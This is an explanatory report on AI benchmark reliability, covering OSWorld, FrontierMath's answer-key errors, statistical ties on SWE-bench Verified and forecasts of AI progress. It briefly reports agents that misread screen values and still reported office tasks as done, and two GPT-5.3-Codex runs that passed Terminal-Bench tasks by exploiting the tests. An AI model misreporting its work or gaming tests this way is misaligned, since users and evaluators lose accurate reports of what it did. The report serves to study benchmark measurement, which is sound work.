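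An agent that clicks a dead button 27 times has really failed, but its model may still be able to do the task. Many failures disappear when the same model gets more steps or attempts. On the official leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9 percent with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1 percent with 50 and 62.9 percent with 100. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6 percent with one attempt per task and scored 69.9 percent with ten. But more steps don't help every model. The older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9 percent with 50 steps and 41.4 percent with 100, so its remaining failures look more like a capability limit. Newer models have since scored far higher.

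The best models now seem able to do short office tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that three models scored 98 percent on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The agents lost few points, but most of those losses reflect a real weakness. They misread values on the screen and usually reported the work as done anyway.

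Longer tasks leave more room for mistakes. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 305 tasks averaging nine steps, each of which depends on the one before. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 percent, compared with 83.4 percent on OSWorld. Failures included misplaced clicks, and Opus 5 sometimes spent more than 50 actions on things unrelated to the task, even when it finished everything. Part of the gap may again come from the benchmark, which deliberately keeps some steps that turn out to be impossible.

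XLANG Lab has released OSWorld 2.0, whose 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had fully completed 41.7 percent of them, as listed in AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026). OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but that is probably the benchmark's partial score, which averages the share of checkpoints passed. Limits of ability are more likely to show up on tasks this long, but so are grading errors, because one wrongly failed checkpoint fails the whole task. If each task had 20 checkpoints and each checkpoint wrongly rejected good work 1 percent of the time, a flawless agent would get credit for only 82 percent of the tasks.

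## FrontierMath: problems judged out of reach in 2025 and solved in 2026

Most of the cases so far began with a disappointing score, which led someone to look for faults in the benchmark. Epoch AI began instead with the limits of the models on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. It gave models many attempts at each problem and estimated how many they would never solve. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) put about 20 percent of the main problem set out of reach.

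The estimate was carefully argued but probably too high, because it allowed for errors in 10 percent of the problems and a 2026 audit found errors in 42 percent. Newer models have since solved most of the main set and all of Tier 4, a separate set of harder problems. Their success doesn't refute the estimate, which was about the models of 2025.

### The problems and the runs

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 with original, unpublished problems from more than 60 mathematicians, and the leading models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI), describes the levels of difficulty. Tier 1 roughly matches hard undergraduate and mathematical olympiad problems, Tier 2 is for advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory research of an early doctoral student. Epoch AI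 added Tier 4 in July 2025. The problem writers for that tier, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent several weeks on a piece of research and condensed the result into one question.

The original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Twelve are public, so scores cover only the other 290 in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4. Epoch AI reports the two sets separately, and its 2025 estimate covers only Tiers 1–3.

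The model answers a problem by submitting a short Python function that returns the result, often a whole number or an exact formula, and a program checks it. The rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* let the model run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. It can use up to a million tokens, but at 660,000 it has to submit an answer. It can't search the web in standard runs, though some other runs allow it.

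The grading program doesn't check the reasoning. According to 量子位, the models' first three Tier 4 solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models hadn't properly justified. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved another Tier 4 problem in early 2026 with the help of a 2011 preprint, which let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed.

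### What repeated attempts can show

A model that fails a problem once might solve it on the next try. To find out, researchers run the model k times on every problem and count the share it solves at least once, which they call pass@k. If the model has probability p of solving a particular problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Averaging this over all the problems gives the expected pass@k. A problem with p = 0 stays unsolved however often the model tries, while any other problem gets solved eventually. The table shows two invented models, each attempting 100 problems:

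| Attempts (k) | Solves 40 problems 70% of the time and 60 never | Solves 20 problems every time and 80 problems 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 36% | 35% |
| 4 | 40% | 48% |
| 8 | 40% | 66% |
| 16 | 40% | 85% |
| 32 | 40% | 97% |

The models look the same after two attempts, but after 32 it is clear that the first has run out of problems it can solve, while the second was only unreliable.

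This works only if lucky guesses are rare. On a multiple-choice test, pass@k would approach 100 percent for a model that picked answers at random. Most FrontierMath answers are too long or complicated to guess. But a flat curve doesn't show why the remaining problems go unsolved, because the first column would look the same if its 60 problems had wrong answer keys.

### The October 2025 estimate

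The best score in a single run was 29 percent at the time. Earlier experiments with language models had suggested that each doubling of the number of attempts adds about the same number of points to pass@k. If so, enough attempts would eventually solve everything. Epoch AI tested this with 32 runs of GPT-5 and also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI agent that can search the web:

| Attempts | GPT-5 | Gain from doubling | ChatGPT Agent | Gain from doubling |
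|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points | 34% | 6.9 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | not run | |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added about one point less than the previous doubling. If that continued, GPT-5 would gain another half point at 64 attempts and then stop, and ChatGPT Agent would gain about 6 more points in total.

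Epoch AI picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. GPT-5 therefore probably could not have solved many more problems with a few more attempts, but it could still have had a very small chance on each. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that gets each of a solution's ten steps right half the time, and so succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If all ten problems were like that, the chance of no success in 1,000 attempts would still be 38 percent.

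Epoch AI then pooled these runs with all its other runs, including 52 of various models from its public results and 20 of OpenAI's o4-mini. The 127 runs had solved 165 of the 290 problems (57 percent) at least once. The models mostly solved the same problems. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other runs had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it could look up obscure results.

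Epoch AI estimated the cap by starting at 57 percent and adding 1 point for further attempts by GPT-5 and 6 for ChatGPT Agent. It had no good way to judge the other models, so it assumed they would add another 6 points between them. It also assumed that none of these gains would overlap, which gives a total of 70 percent. Of the remaining 30 percent, it set aside 10 points for problems with errors. That left 20 percent, or about 58 problems, as likely out of reach.

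The 57 percent figure is a count, but the rest is extrapolation and, as Epoch AI acknowledged, partly guesswork. Most of the assumptions were generous to the models. The allowance for errors also looked generous, since Epoch AI had originally estimated that 7 percent of the problems had errors and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 percent.

### Errors in the problems

The allowance was far too small. Before the benchmark's release, Epoch AI had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time, and about 1 in 20 needed correction. But in January 2026 it found that faults in two Tier 4 problems had affected scores. In one, the grader was wrong, and regrading showed that GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, had solved the problem. A public problem was also misstated, and several models had answered 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the question as written.

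OpenAI then noticed more errors than expected while testing its models, according to 量子位. Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians reviewed each one. In May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time the corrected version came out on June 12, the share with errors had risen to 42 percent. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4.

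Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board while the models' ranking stayed similar. This suggests that many of the errors had probably caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

In Tiers 1–3, 128 of the 300 problems (about 43 percent) had errors. If none of those could be passed, the highest possible score was 57 percent, almost exactly the share that the pooled 2025 runs had solved. It is therefore arithmetically possible that the 2025 models had between them solved every sound problem.

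That is an extreme case, since models can sometimes work out what a flawed question was meant to ask. At the other extreme, if errors were no more common among the 30 percent of problems beyond Epoch AI's cap than among the rest, about 17 percent of the benchmark would have been both sound and out of reach. Errors were probably more common among the unsolved problems, so the figure should be lower. But some of the flawed problems may also have been too hard for these models even when stated correctly. Running the 2025 models repeatedly on the corrected problems would give a much better estimate.

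### Later scores on Tiers 1–3

Epoch AI had suggested that later gains would reflect greater reliability if new models mostly solved problems that some earlier run had solved, and new abilities if they solved many that no run had solved.

GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 percent on the old version in early 2026, 21 points above the best single run in October 2025. The 2025 runs together had solved 57 percent, so greater reliability could explain the whole gain. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on the corrected version. It solved about 248 of 285 private problems, at least 83 more than all the 2025 runs together.

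Even so, those 83 don't necessarily reflect new abilities. Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems in the meantime, and all 83 could be among them. The models did improve a great deal, but these totals don't show how many sound problems went from being out of reach to being solved.

### From 5 to 97.6 percent on Tier 4

The record for Tier 4 is clearer, partly because the models of 2025 had solved so little of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the results for GPT-5 Pro in this table:

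| Date | Version | High score | Problems any model had ever solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Original | about 5% | 3 |
| Autumn 2025 | Original | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) | 9 of 48 |
| Early 2026 | Original | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 20 of 48 |
| June 2026 | Corrected | 88% (Claude Fable 5) | not reported |
| September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | all |

The score OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra at its release corresponds to 40 of the 41 remaining private problems. Astra also solved the last problem that no model had solved before. According to 量子位, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated.

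Corrections can't explain all of this. Epoch AI changed at most 14 of the remaining 41 problems, 12 in June and two in January, so at least 27 stayed the same. At most nine of those 27 had been solved by autumn 2025. At least 18 unchanged problems were therefore solved for the first time within about a year, and that improvement must have come from the models or the way people ran them.

Comparing the same model's scores on both versions gives a rough idea of how much the corrections added. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied that draws partly on a secondary leaderboard, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 35.4 percent on the original Tier 4 (17 of 48 problems) and 72.5 percent on the corrected one (about 29 of 41). Only 12 problems were corrected in June, so the corrections could explain the whole jump only if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before and passed all 12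 afterwards. It is more likely that some luck in the second run contributed. Google's AI co-mathematician rose from 48 to 75.6 percent, which requires only eight more solved problems, although its first run didn't have the usual limit on computing power.

Using GPT-5.5 as the link, the 93-point rise since July 2025 splits roughly as follows:

- Newer models gained about 30 points on the original problems, with some help from larger token budgets.
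- The switch to the corrected problems added up to 37 points.
- Newer models gained another 25 points on the corrected problems.

How much of the rise in scores is due to corrections rather than newer models depends on when the corrections were made. If Epoch AI had removed all 19 flawed problems at the start, the best score in July 2025 would have been about 8 percent instead of 5, and almost all of the later rise would have come from newer models. Without any corrections, even a perfect model might have scored only about 60 percent, because grading errors lower strong models' scores the most, as on CORE-Bench.

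Larger token budgets explain a small part of the improvement. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its token limit tenfold because models were increasingly reaching the old one. GPT-5 had scored 25 percent on Tiers 1–3 with the old limit and 29 percent with ten times as many tokens.

OpenAI's access to the benchmark probably doesn't explain the rise either. The company funded FrontierMath and has the questions and solutions for 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems. But GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the 20 that Epoch AI holds back (55 percent) than on the rest (25 percent), though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even if all seven removed problems came from the held-back set, 13 remained, and Astra must have solved at least 12.

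### Current models and future models

When Epoch AI published its 2025 estimate, it also expected a single model to score around 70 percent on Tiers 1–3 in the first half of 2026, so it clearly didn't think the limit would last. A success by Claude Fable 5 doesn't count against an estimate about GPT-5. Refuting the estimate would require evidence that the 2025 models could solve many more of the problems. The January correction provided such evidence for one Tier 4 problem, which it showed GPT-5 Pro had already solved.

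Epoch AI's website also suggested that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades, according to 量子位. That prediction about future models failed within 14 months. Pass@k results could not have supported it, because running GPT-5 a thousand more times doesn't show what a differently trained model can do.

Epoch AI has since moved on to problems that mathematicians haven't solved. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures for *FrontierMath Erdős* that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a correct proof can't be marked wrong because of an error in an answer key. They tested five systems with a budget of $300 per problem, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, resolved two. The other 66 may need a better model or a larger budget. Nobody had solved them when the benchmark came out, so there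 was no known solution to use in judging how far they were beyond the systems' abilities.

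## Leaderboards whose top agents tie

A leaderboard can also appear to plateau because it is too coarse to distinguish its best agents. On SWE-bench's public leaderboard, which lists agents from 2025 and earlier, the top two agents each passed 396 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the tenth passed 378. These ten agents could easily have ranked in a different order on another 500 similar tasks.

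There is strong evidence that this benchmark can't rank its top ten agents. The evidence that pass-or-fail grading hides large differences between agents is more limited, because it comes mostly from tasks that measure a quantity, such as how fast a program runs.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues built an index of how tightly the top scores cluster. It compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. The first step is to estimate the standard error of each score, which is the typical error that comes from testing on a limited number of tasks, n:

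SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / √n )

The textbook formula divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions don't get a tiny error and a very low index. The gap between the two scores is then measured against their combined error:

SE_Δ = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

S = exp(−R²)

The index S is 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score, and it approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

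SWE-bench Verified is a good example. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's five best agents scored between 76.4 and 78.8 percent at the end of 2025. The benchmark has 500 tasks, and the square root of 500 is about 22.4, so the combined error is √((0.788 × 0.212 + 0.764 × 0.236) / 22.4), or 0.125. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five scores is 0.024, or 0.19 times the combined error. This gives S = exp(−0.19²) = 0.96, which is very high saturation.

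By this measure, 29 of the 60 language benchmarks in the study had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Only a handful of the 60 test agents. The count also depends heavily on the square root. With the textbook formula, the index for SWE-bench Verified falls from 0.96 to 0.44, which is moderate. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18 percent stayed in the same category, but the ranking barely changed. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

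The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it also can't show whether scores stopped rising because of unfair tests or limited ability. LiveBench, whose developers regularly refresh its questions, has an index of 0.99 even though its best models score only about 79 percent. Akhtar and colleagues think this is probably stagnation, meaning later models may still improve.

The study found that the 40 benchmarks with documented problems, such as wrong answers or contamination, were more saturated than the other 20. But they were also about 20 months older on average, and older benchmarks tend to be more saturated. Defects may cause saturation, or people may have had more time to find the defects in older benchmarks.

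### Comparing agents task by task

The index treats the top scores as if they came from separate tests, but the agents on a leaderboard attempt the same tasks, so comparing them task by task can be more sensitive. Liu and colleagues found that the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified all passed the same 285 tasks and all failed another 51, so only the other 164 affect their order. The top two agents had different results on only 36 tasks, and each passed 18 that the other failed.

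Suppose that one agent alone passes b tasks and another alone passes c. If the agents are equally good, each disputed task is like a coin toss, and the difference is statistically significant only if roughly:

|b − c| > 1.96 · √(b + c)

Among the top thirty agents, there are typically 61 tasks that only one of two neighbours in the ranking solves. For their scores to differ significantly, one agent would have to solve about 15 more tasks than the other, a gap of 3 percentage points, but the typical gap is one task. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. The method does detect large differences. On the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2 to 52.6 percent, it found significant differences in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

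Separating tied agents by adding more tasks of the same kind would require a much larger benchmark. If two agents disagree on 54 tasks and their scores differ by two tasks, the benchmark would have to be about 52 times as large (1.96² × 54 / 2²), or 26,000 tasks, for that gap to be statistically significant. If one agent won 60 percent of the disputed tasks instead, about 900 tasks in total would be enough. So whether new tasks consistently favour one agent matters more than how many there are.

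Removing the tasks that all the leaders pass doesn't help separate neighbouring agents either. Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks where the top twenty agents' results differed. The gap between the first agent and the thirtieth grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but neighbours still didn't differ significantly, because the comparison already excluded tasks on which both agents got the same result.

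Many agent benchmarks are much smaller than SWE-bench Verified. An agent that wins all five of five disputed tasks still hasn't shown a significant difference, because the chance of such a one-sided result between equal agents is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3 percent. With six out of six, the chance is 3.1 percent, which is below the usual limit of 5 percent. The smallest detectable gap is therefore six tasks, even if the weaker agent never passes a task that the stronger one fails. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, applied this minimum to seven benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They also tested every pair of runs, with a stricter threshold to allow for the many comparisons:

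| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest detectable gap | Pairs of runs with no significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 18.2 points | 100% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 13.3 | 67.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 12.5 | 40.1% |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | 50 | 12.0 | 79.8% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 9.2 | 100% |
| GAIA (questions for assistants with tools) | 165 | 3.6 | 32.4% |
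| USACO (programming olympiad) | 307 | 2.0 | 21.9% |

On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 solved four fewer tasks than Opus 4.1 in the standard scaffold, a difference too small to show a decline. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a run that cost $34 scored 14.6 points below one that cost $171, and even this difference wasn't statistically significant.

These tests also treat each agent's recorded run as fixed, so they leave out the error that arises because the same agent would score somewhat differently if it ran again. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. If both agents vary that much, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2 points.

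### Ten agents in one tier

Dong, Zhan and Hu grouped statistically tied agents into tiers. They went down the ranking and started a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the leader of the current one. A leader may owe its position partly to luck, and comparing many pairs will produce some false differences. To account for both, they repeatedly shuffled the agents' names within each task and measured how large the gaps became by chance. In simulations with ten equally good agents, the method wrongly split them only 3 to 6 percent of the time.

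In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier. The test would detect a true gap of about 6.3 points four times out of five, so it was unlikely to separate even the first agent from the tenth. The single tier isn't certain, because when Dong, Zhan and Hu resampled the tasks, the ten agents split into two tiers in 59 percent of the trials. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed a single tier.

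Liu and colleagues reached a similar result with a simpler test. They sorted the top thirty agents into three tiers, with only eight agents in the first, so the top ten fell into two tiers. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, the top thirty fell into two tiers instead of three. They stress that agents may share a tier only because there is too little evidence to separate them, so a shared tier doesn't prove that they are equally good.

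The ten agents' individual scores were not a hard ceiling, because the agents passed different tasks. Dong, Zhan and Hu found that 91 percent of the tasks were passed by at least one of the ten. Liu and colleagues, using a slightly earlier copy of the leaderboard, counted 449 such tasks, or about 90 percent. By either count, more than half of the 104 tasks that each leader failed were passed by at least one other agent in the top ten.

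The combined figure of 91 percent includes lucky passes, so it doesn't mean that one of these agents could have scored that high. The agents also didn't specialise in different kinds of task. The stronger of two leading agents typically passed 93.5 percent of the tasks that the weaker one passed. Liu and colleagues would expect 77.4 percent if the passes were spread at random.

The tie is also weak evidence about progress between generations. Claude Mythos Preview's 13-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is about twice the smallest gap the benchmark can reliably detect. A benchmark that cannot rank similar agents may therefore still detect a large improvement.

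### What stronger tests change

Some of the patches counted as passes in these tied scores are wrong. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to write stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. The model first wrote tests for unusual cases and loosened any that depended on details of the original fix. A program then found lines of code connected to the fix that the tests never ran, and GPT-5 wrote tests for those too. In a second stage, the model wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then added tests to catch them.

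In one task, Django's database client has to pass a password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The original test uses a text password. Twenty-five patches passed it but would fail if the password were a number, and the new test rejects them. Yu and colleagues' summary of the request doesn't mention numeric passwords, so the new test is arguably too strict.

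The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the top thirty agents, or 19.8 percent. The highest-scoring agent fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent and from first place to fifth. Dong, Zhan and Hu, who used a later copy of the leaderboard, put the rejection rate at 17.7 percent for the median agent.

Like the original benchmark's tests, the new tests can be too strict. When Yu and colleagues checked them by hand, they found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests tied to the original fix, and they corrected these before calculating the final figures. Even without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, about 15 percent of the total. The tests may still be too strict in places the check missed.

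With better tests, the first tier of the top thirty in Dong, Zhan and Hu's analysis shrank from 23 agents to 5. But the 18 agents that dropped out were still almost impossible to separate from one another, and there was still no significant difference between any two agents next to each other in the ranking.

The new order of neighbouring agents is no more reliable than the old one. The correction reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been exactly tied. Dong, Zhan and Hu also deleted the same share of passes at random, and this reversed about 8 pairs too. Neighbours are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, so almost any change of this size reorders some of them.

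### Scores that stop at the reference solution

Pass-or-fail grading can also hide differences because an agent gets no credit for exceeding the requirement. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 40 problems from contests on AtCoder, a Japanese programming site. In one, a program must choose a certain number of deliveries from a large set on a map and plan a short route that makes each pickup before its drop-off. Finding the best possible route would take far too much computing, so contestants keep improving their programs for hours or weeks. Each contest typically draws about 1,000 people.

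The benchmark converts an agent's place among the human contestants into a performance rating, usually between 0 and 3,500. In 2025, the average person was rated 1,260, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1,044 with one answer per problem. Models have improved a lot since then. Dong, Zhan and Hu analysed results from 145 models and found that nearly half of the runs beat the median human.

They then regraded ALE-Bench runs as pass or fail, as most agent benchmarks do, with a model passing a problem if it matched the median human. The official ratings separate the top ten models into three tiers. Under pass/fail grading, five models pass 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten form a single tier. In a contest with 1,000 people, models that place 5th and 400th would both pass. Partial credit for runs below the median human doesn't help separate the top models, because they rarely fall below it.

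This failure is simulated, since ALE-Bench never used pass-or-fail grading. But the comparison does a good job of isolating the effect of the grading, because the models, problems and runs are the same under both methods.

Raising the threshold for success breaks ties only temporarily, because a single threshold separates only agents that perform close to it. Dong, Zhan and Hu compared models released by the end of 2025 with later ones. A threshold at the level of the contest winner split the later top ten into two tiers, but 89 percent of the earlier models then scored zero on every problem. A threshold chosen to separate the earlier models put the later top ten into one tier.

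Developers usually respond to a saturated benchmark by releasing a new version. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, removes saturated tasks, repairs others and adjusts the time and memory agents get. It has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, which reduces noise. But new versions make it harder to follow progress. Dong, Zhan and Hu examined the reports that seven AI companies published with 57 flagship models. Only about a third of the agent results in a report could be compared with results for the company's previous flagship.

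### A score with room at the top

Dong, Zhan and Hu propose a graded score that continues past the reference. Let J be the quantity that a task measures, such as speed, with J_base as the baseline and J_ref as the result of a human or expert. An agent whose work fails the validity check gets 0. Otherwise, its score is:

s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base), limited to between 0 and 3

Suppose an expert makes a program four times as fast. An agent that makes it twice as fast scores log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. An agent that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes the program eight times as fast scores 1.5. If agents only passed or failed, with the pass mark at the expert's level, the last two would get the same result.

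The logarithm gives each doubling the same credit, and the upper limit prevents one extraordinary result from deciding the whole score. A linear score has that problem on ALE-Bench, where 5 percent of the tasks would supply 79 percent of the total. The graded score restores the three tiers on ALE-Bench, but the results on other benchmarks are mixed:

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers with pass or fail | Tiers with partial credit up to the reference | Tiers with credit beyond it |
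|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (speeding up numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (speeding up real software) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine learning contests) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's software tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available |

The tiers cover the ten best models, except on SWE-fficiency, which has only seven models. Giving credit for results better than the reference increased the number of tiers on two of the four benchmarks where Dong, Zhan and Hu could test it. On MLE-bench it reduced the number, because pass-or-fail grading already separated the top models and a few extreme contest results added noise.

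A graded score can also fail to separate agents because of how it combines tasks. SWE-fficiency's official score measures speedups but averages them with the harmonic mean, which gives the worst results the most weight. Failed tasks therefore dominate the score, and all seven models end up in one tier.

### The Terminal-Bench re-run

Some pass-or-fail tests measure a quantity but don't report it. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test times the agent's query but reports only whether it met a threshold. Dong, Zhan and Hu found 18 tasks of this kind among the benchmark's 89. They changed the tests for 13 of them to print the measurement, then ran four models three times on each task.

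Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass rate, while GPT-5.3-Codex did worse. But the tied models differed widely in measured performance. On a task to speed up an investment portfolio calculation, all three passed on every run, but the median speedup was 10.9 times for Opus 5 and 1.3 times for the other two. On a task to reconstruct a neural network, the median error ranged from 0.016 to 0.60, a more than 35-fold difference.

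The measurements also helped expose false passes. Two GPT-5.3-Codex runs had passed by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, and the measured values for both stood out.

However, large differences on single tasks did not produce a clear overall ranking. The graded results separated four of the six pairs of models, only one more than the pass rates did. The additional pair was Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their difference disappeared when Dong, Zhan and Hu compared only passing runs. With three attempts per task, a few unusual runs can have a large effect.

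It is also unclear how much of the difference reflects ability. An agent that stops once its program is fast enough might have been able to make it faster. To measure what agents can do, benchmark designers should instruct them to get the best possible result and tell them that the score depends on it.

Many benchmarks have nothing comparable to measure. Dong, Zhan and Hu checked 30 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld-Verified and found none that compared a quantity with a threshold. Because the samples were so small, up to about a tenth of the tasks could still make such a comparison. But most bug fixes and office tasks would have to be rewritten around something measurable to get a graded score, such as how much faster the repaired program runs.

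## Forecasts and claims of slowing built on stalled scores

Two forecasts put the best SWE-bench Verified score for 2025 at 85 to 88 percent, but it ended the year at about 81. Some people took the shortfall as a sign that AI was progressing more slowly than expected. Broken tasks may explain part of the year-end shortfall, but they explain little of the larger one in August. Other measures of AI progress kept rising over the same months, and by April 2026 a model had passed both forecasts.

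### Two forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. A footnote predicted that agents would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025. The best score was 74.5 percent, from Claude Opus 4.1, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario. GPT-5 scored 74.9 percent in August, but on only 477 of the 500 tasks.

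The other forecast comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. It asked 421 people, most of them early in AI careers, to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Score known when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (later updated to 71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
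| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (later updated to 24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecasters were too optimistic about only one of the five benchmarks. If overall AI progress had been slower than they expected, they would probably have been too optimistic about the other four as well. FrontierMath scores may even have understated progress, since auditors later found errors in 42 percent of its problems.

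Epoch AI's post called the SWE-bench result "slightly puzzling" because the arguments for a high score had seemed sound. Companies were working hard on this benchmark, and scores often climb quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. The post gave two reasons to doubt that flawed tasks had capped scores at 80 percent. Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were flawed, and Epoch AI's own runs of many models had solved 87 percent of the tasks at least once.

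Later models confirmed the author's claim that there was no cap at 80 percent. But the 87 percent figure doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because it pools many models and so includes tasks that one of them passed by luck or from memory. If a test accepts only one of several reasonable fixes, some model will eventually pass it, but the test still lowers individual models' scores.

### The 65 percent figure

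AI Futures Project concluded in February 2026 that progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario. For each numerical prediction, it estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. It then averaged these estimates within categories and combined the categories, which gave 58 to 66 percent depending on the method. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave 75 percent, but seven of them were about computing power, and AI Futures Project didn't want that subject to dominate.

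SWE-bench Verified had a limited influence on the result. AI Futures Project put the starting score at 72 percent, so the scenario predicted a gain of 13 points. The actual gain was 2.5 points, or 19 percent of the prediction. If the benchmark's multiplier was 0.19, leaving it out would raise the direct average from 75 to 79 percent. The benchmark has more weight when the average is taken by category. If there were five categories and the benchmark made up half of one, a score on schedule would have raised the total by about 8 points, from 65 to 73 percent.

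Another prediction, about how much AI speeds up AI research, also lowered the figure, but this had little to do with progress in 2025. The forecasters had decided that their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario was too high, which made actual progress look further behind.

AI Futures Project called progress on SWE-bench Verified "surprisingly slow" without discussing broken tasks. OpenAI's audit came out only that month, but Brand and Denain's estimate had been public since the previous June. Considering that estimate would have made little difference here, because an agent can still score 85 percent on a benchmark where 10 percent of the tasks are impossible.

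At the 65 percent pace, the scenario's final stage, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which pushed the range back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The authors soon came to expect faster progress. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of them moved the median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions because they were old, so its estimate reflects neither the SWE-bench miss nor the later jump in scores.

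### The argument that agents were behind schedule

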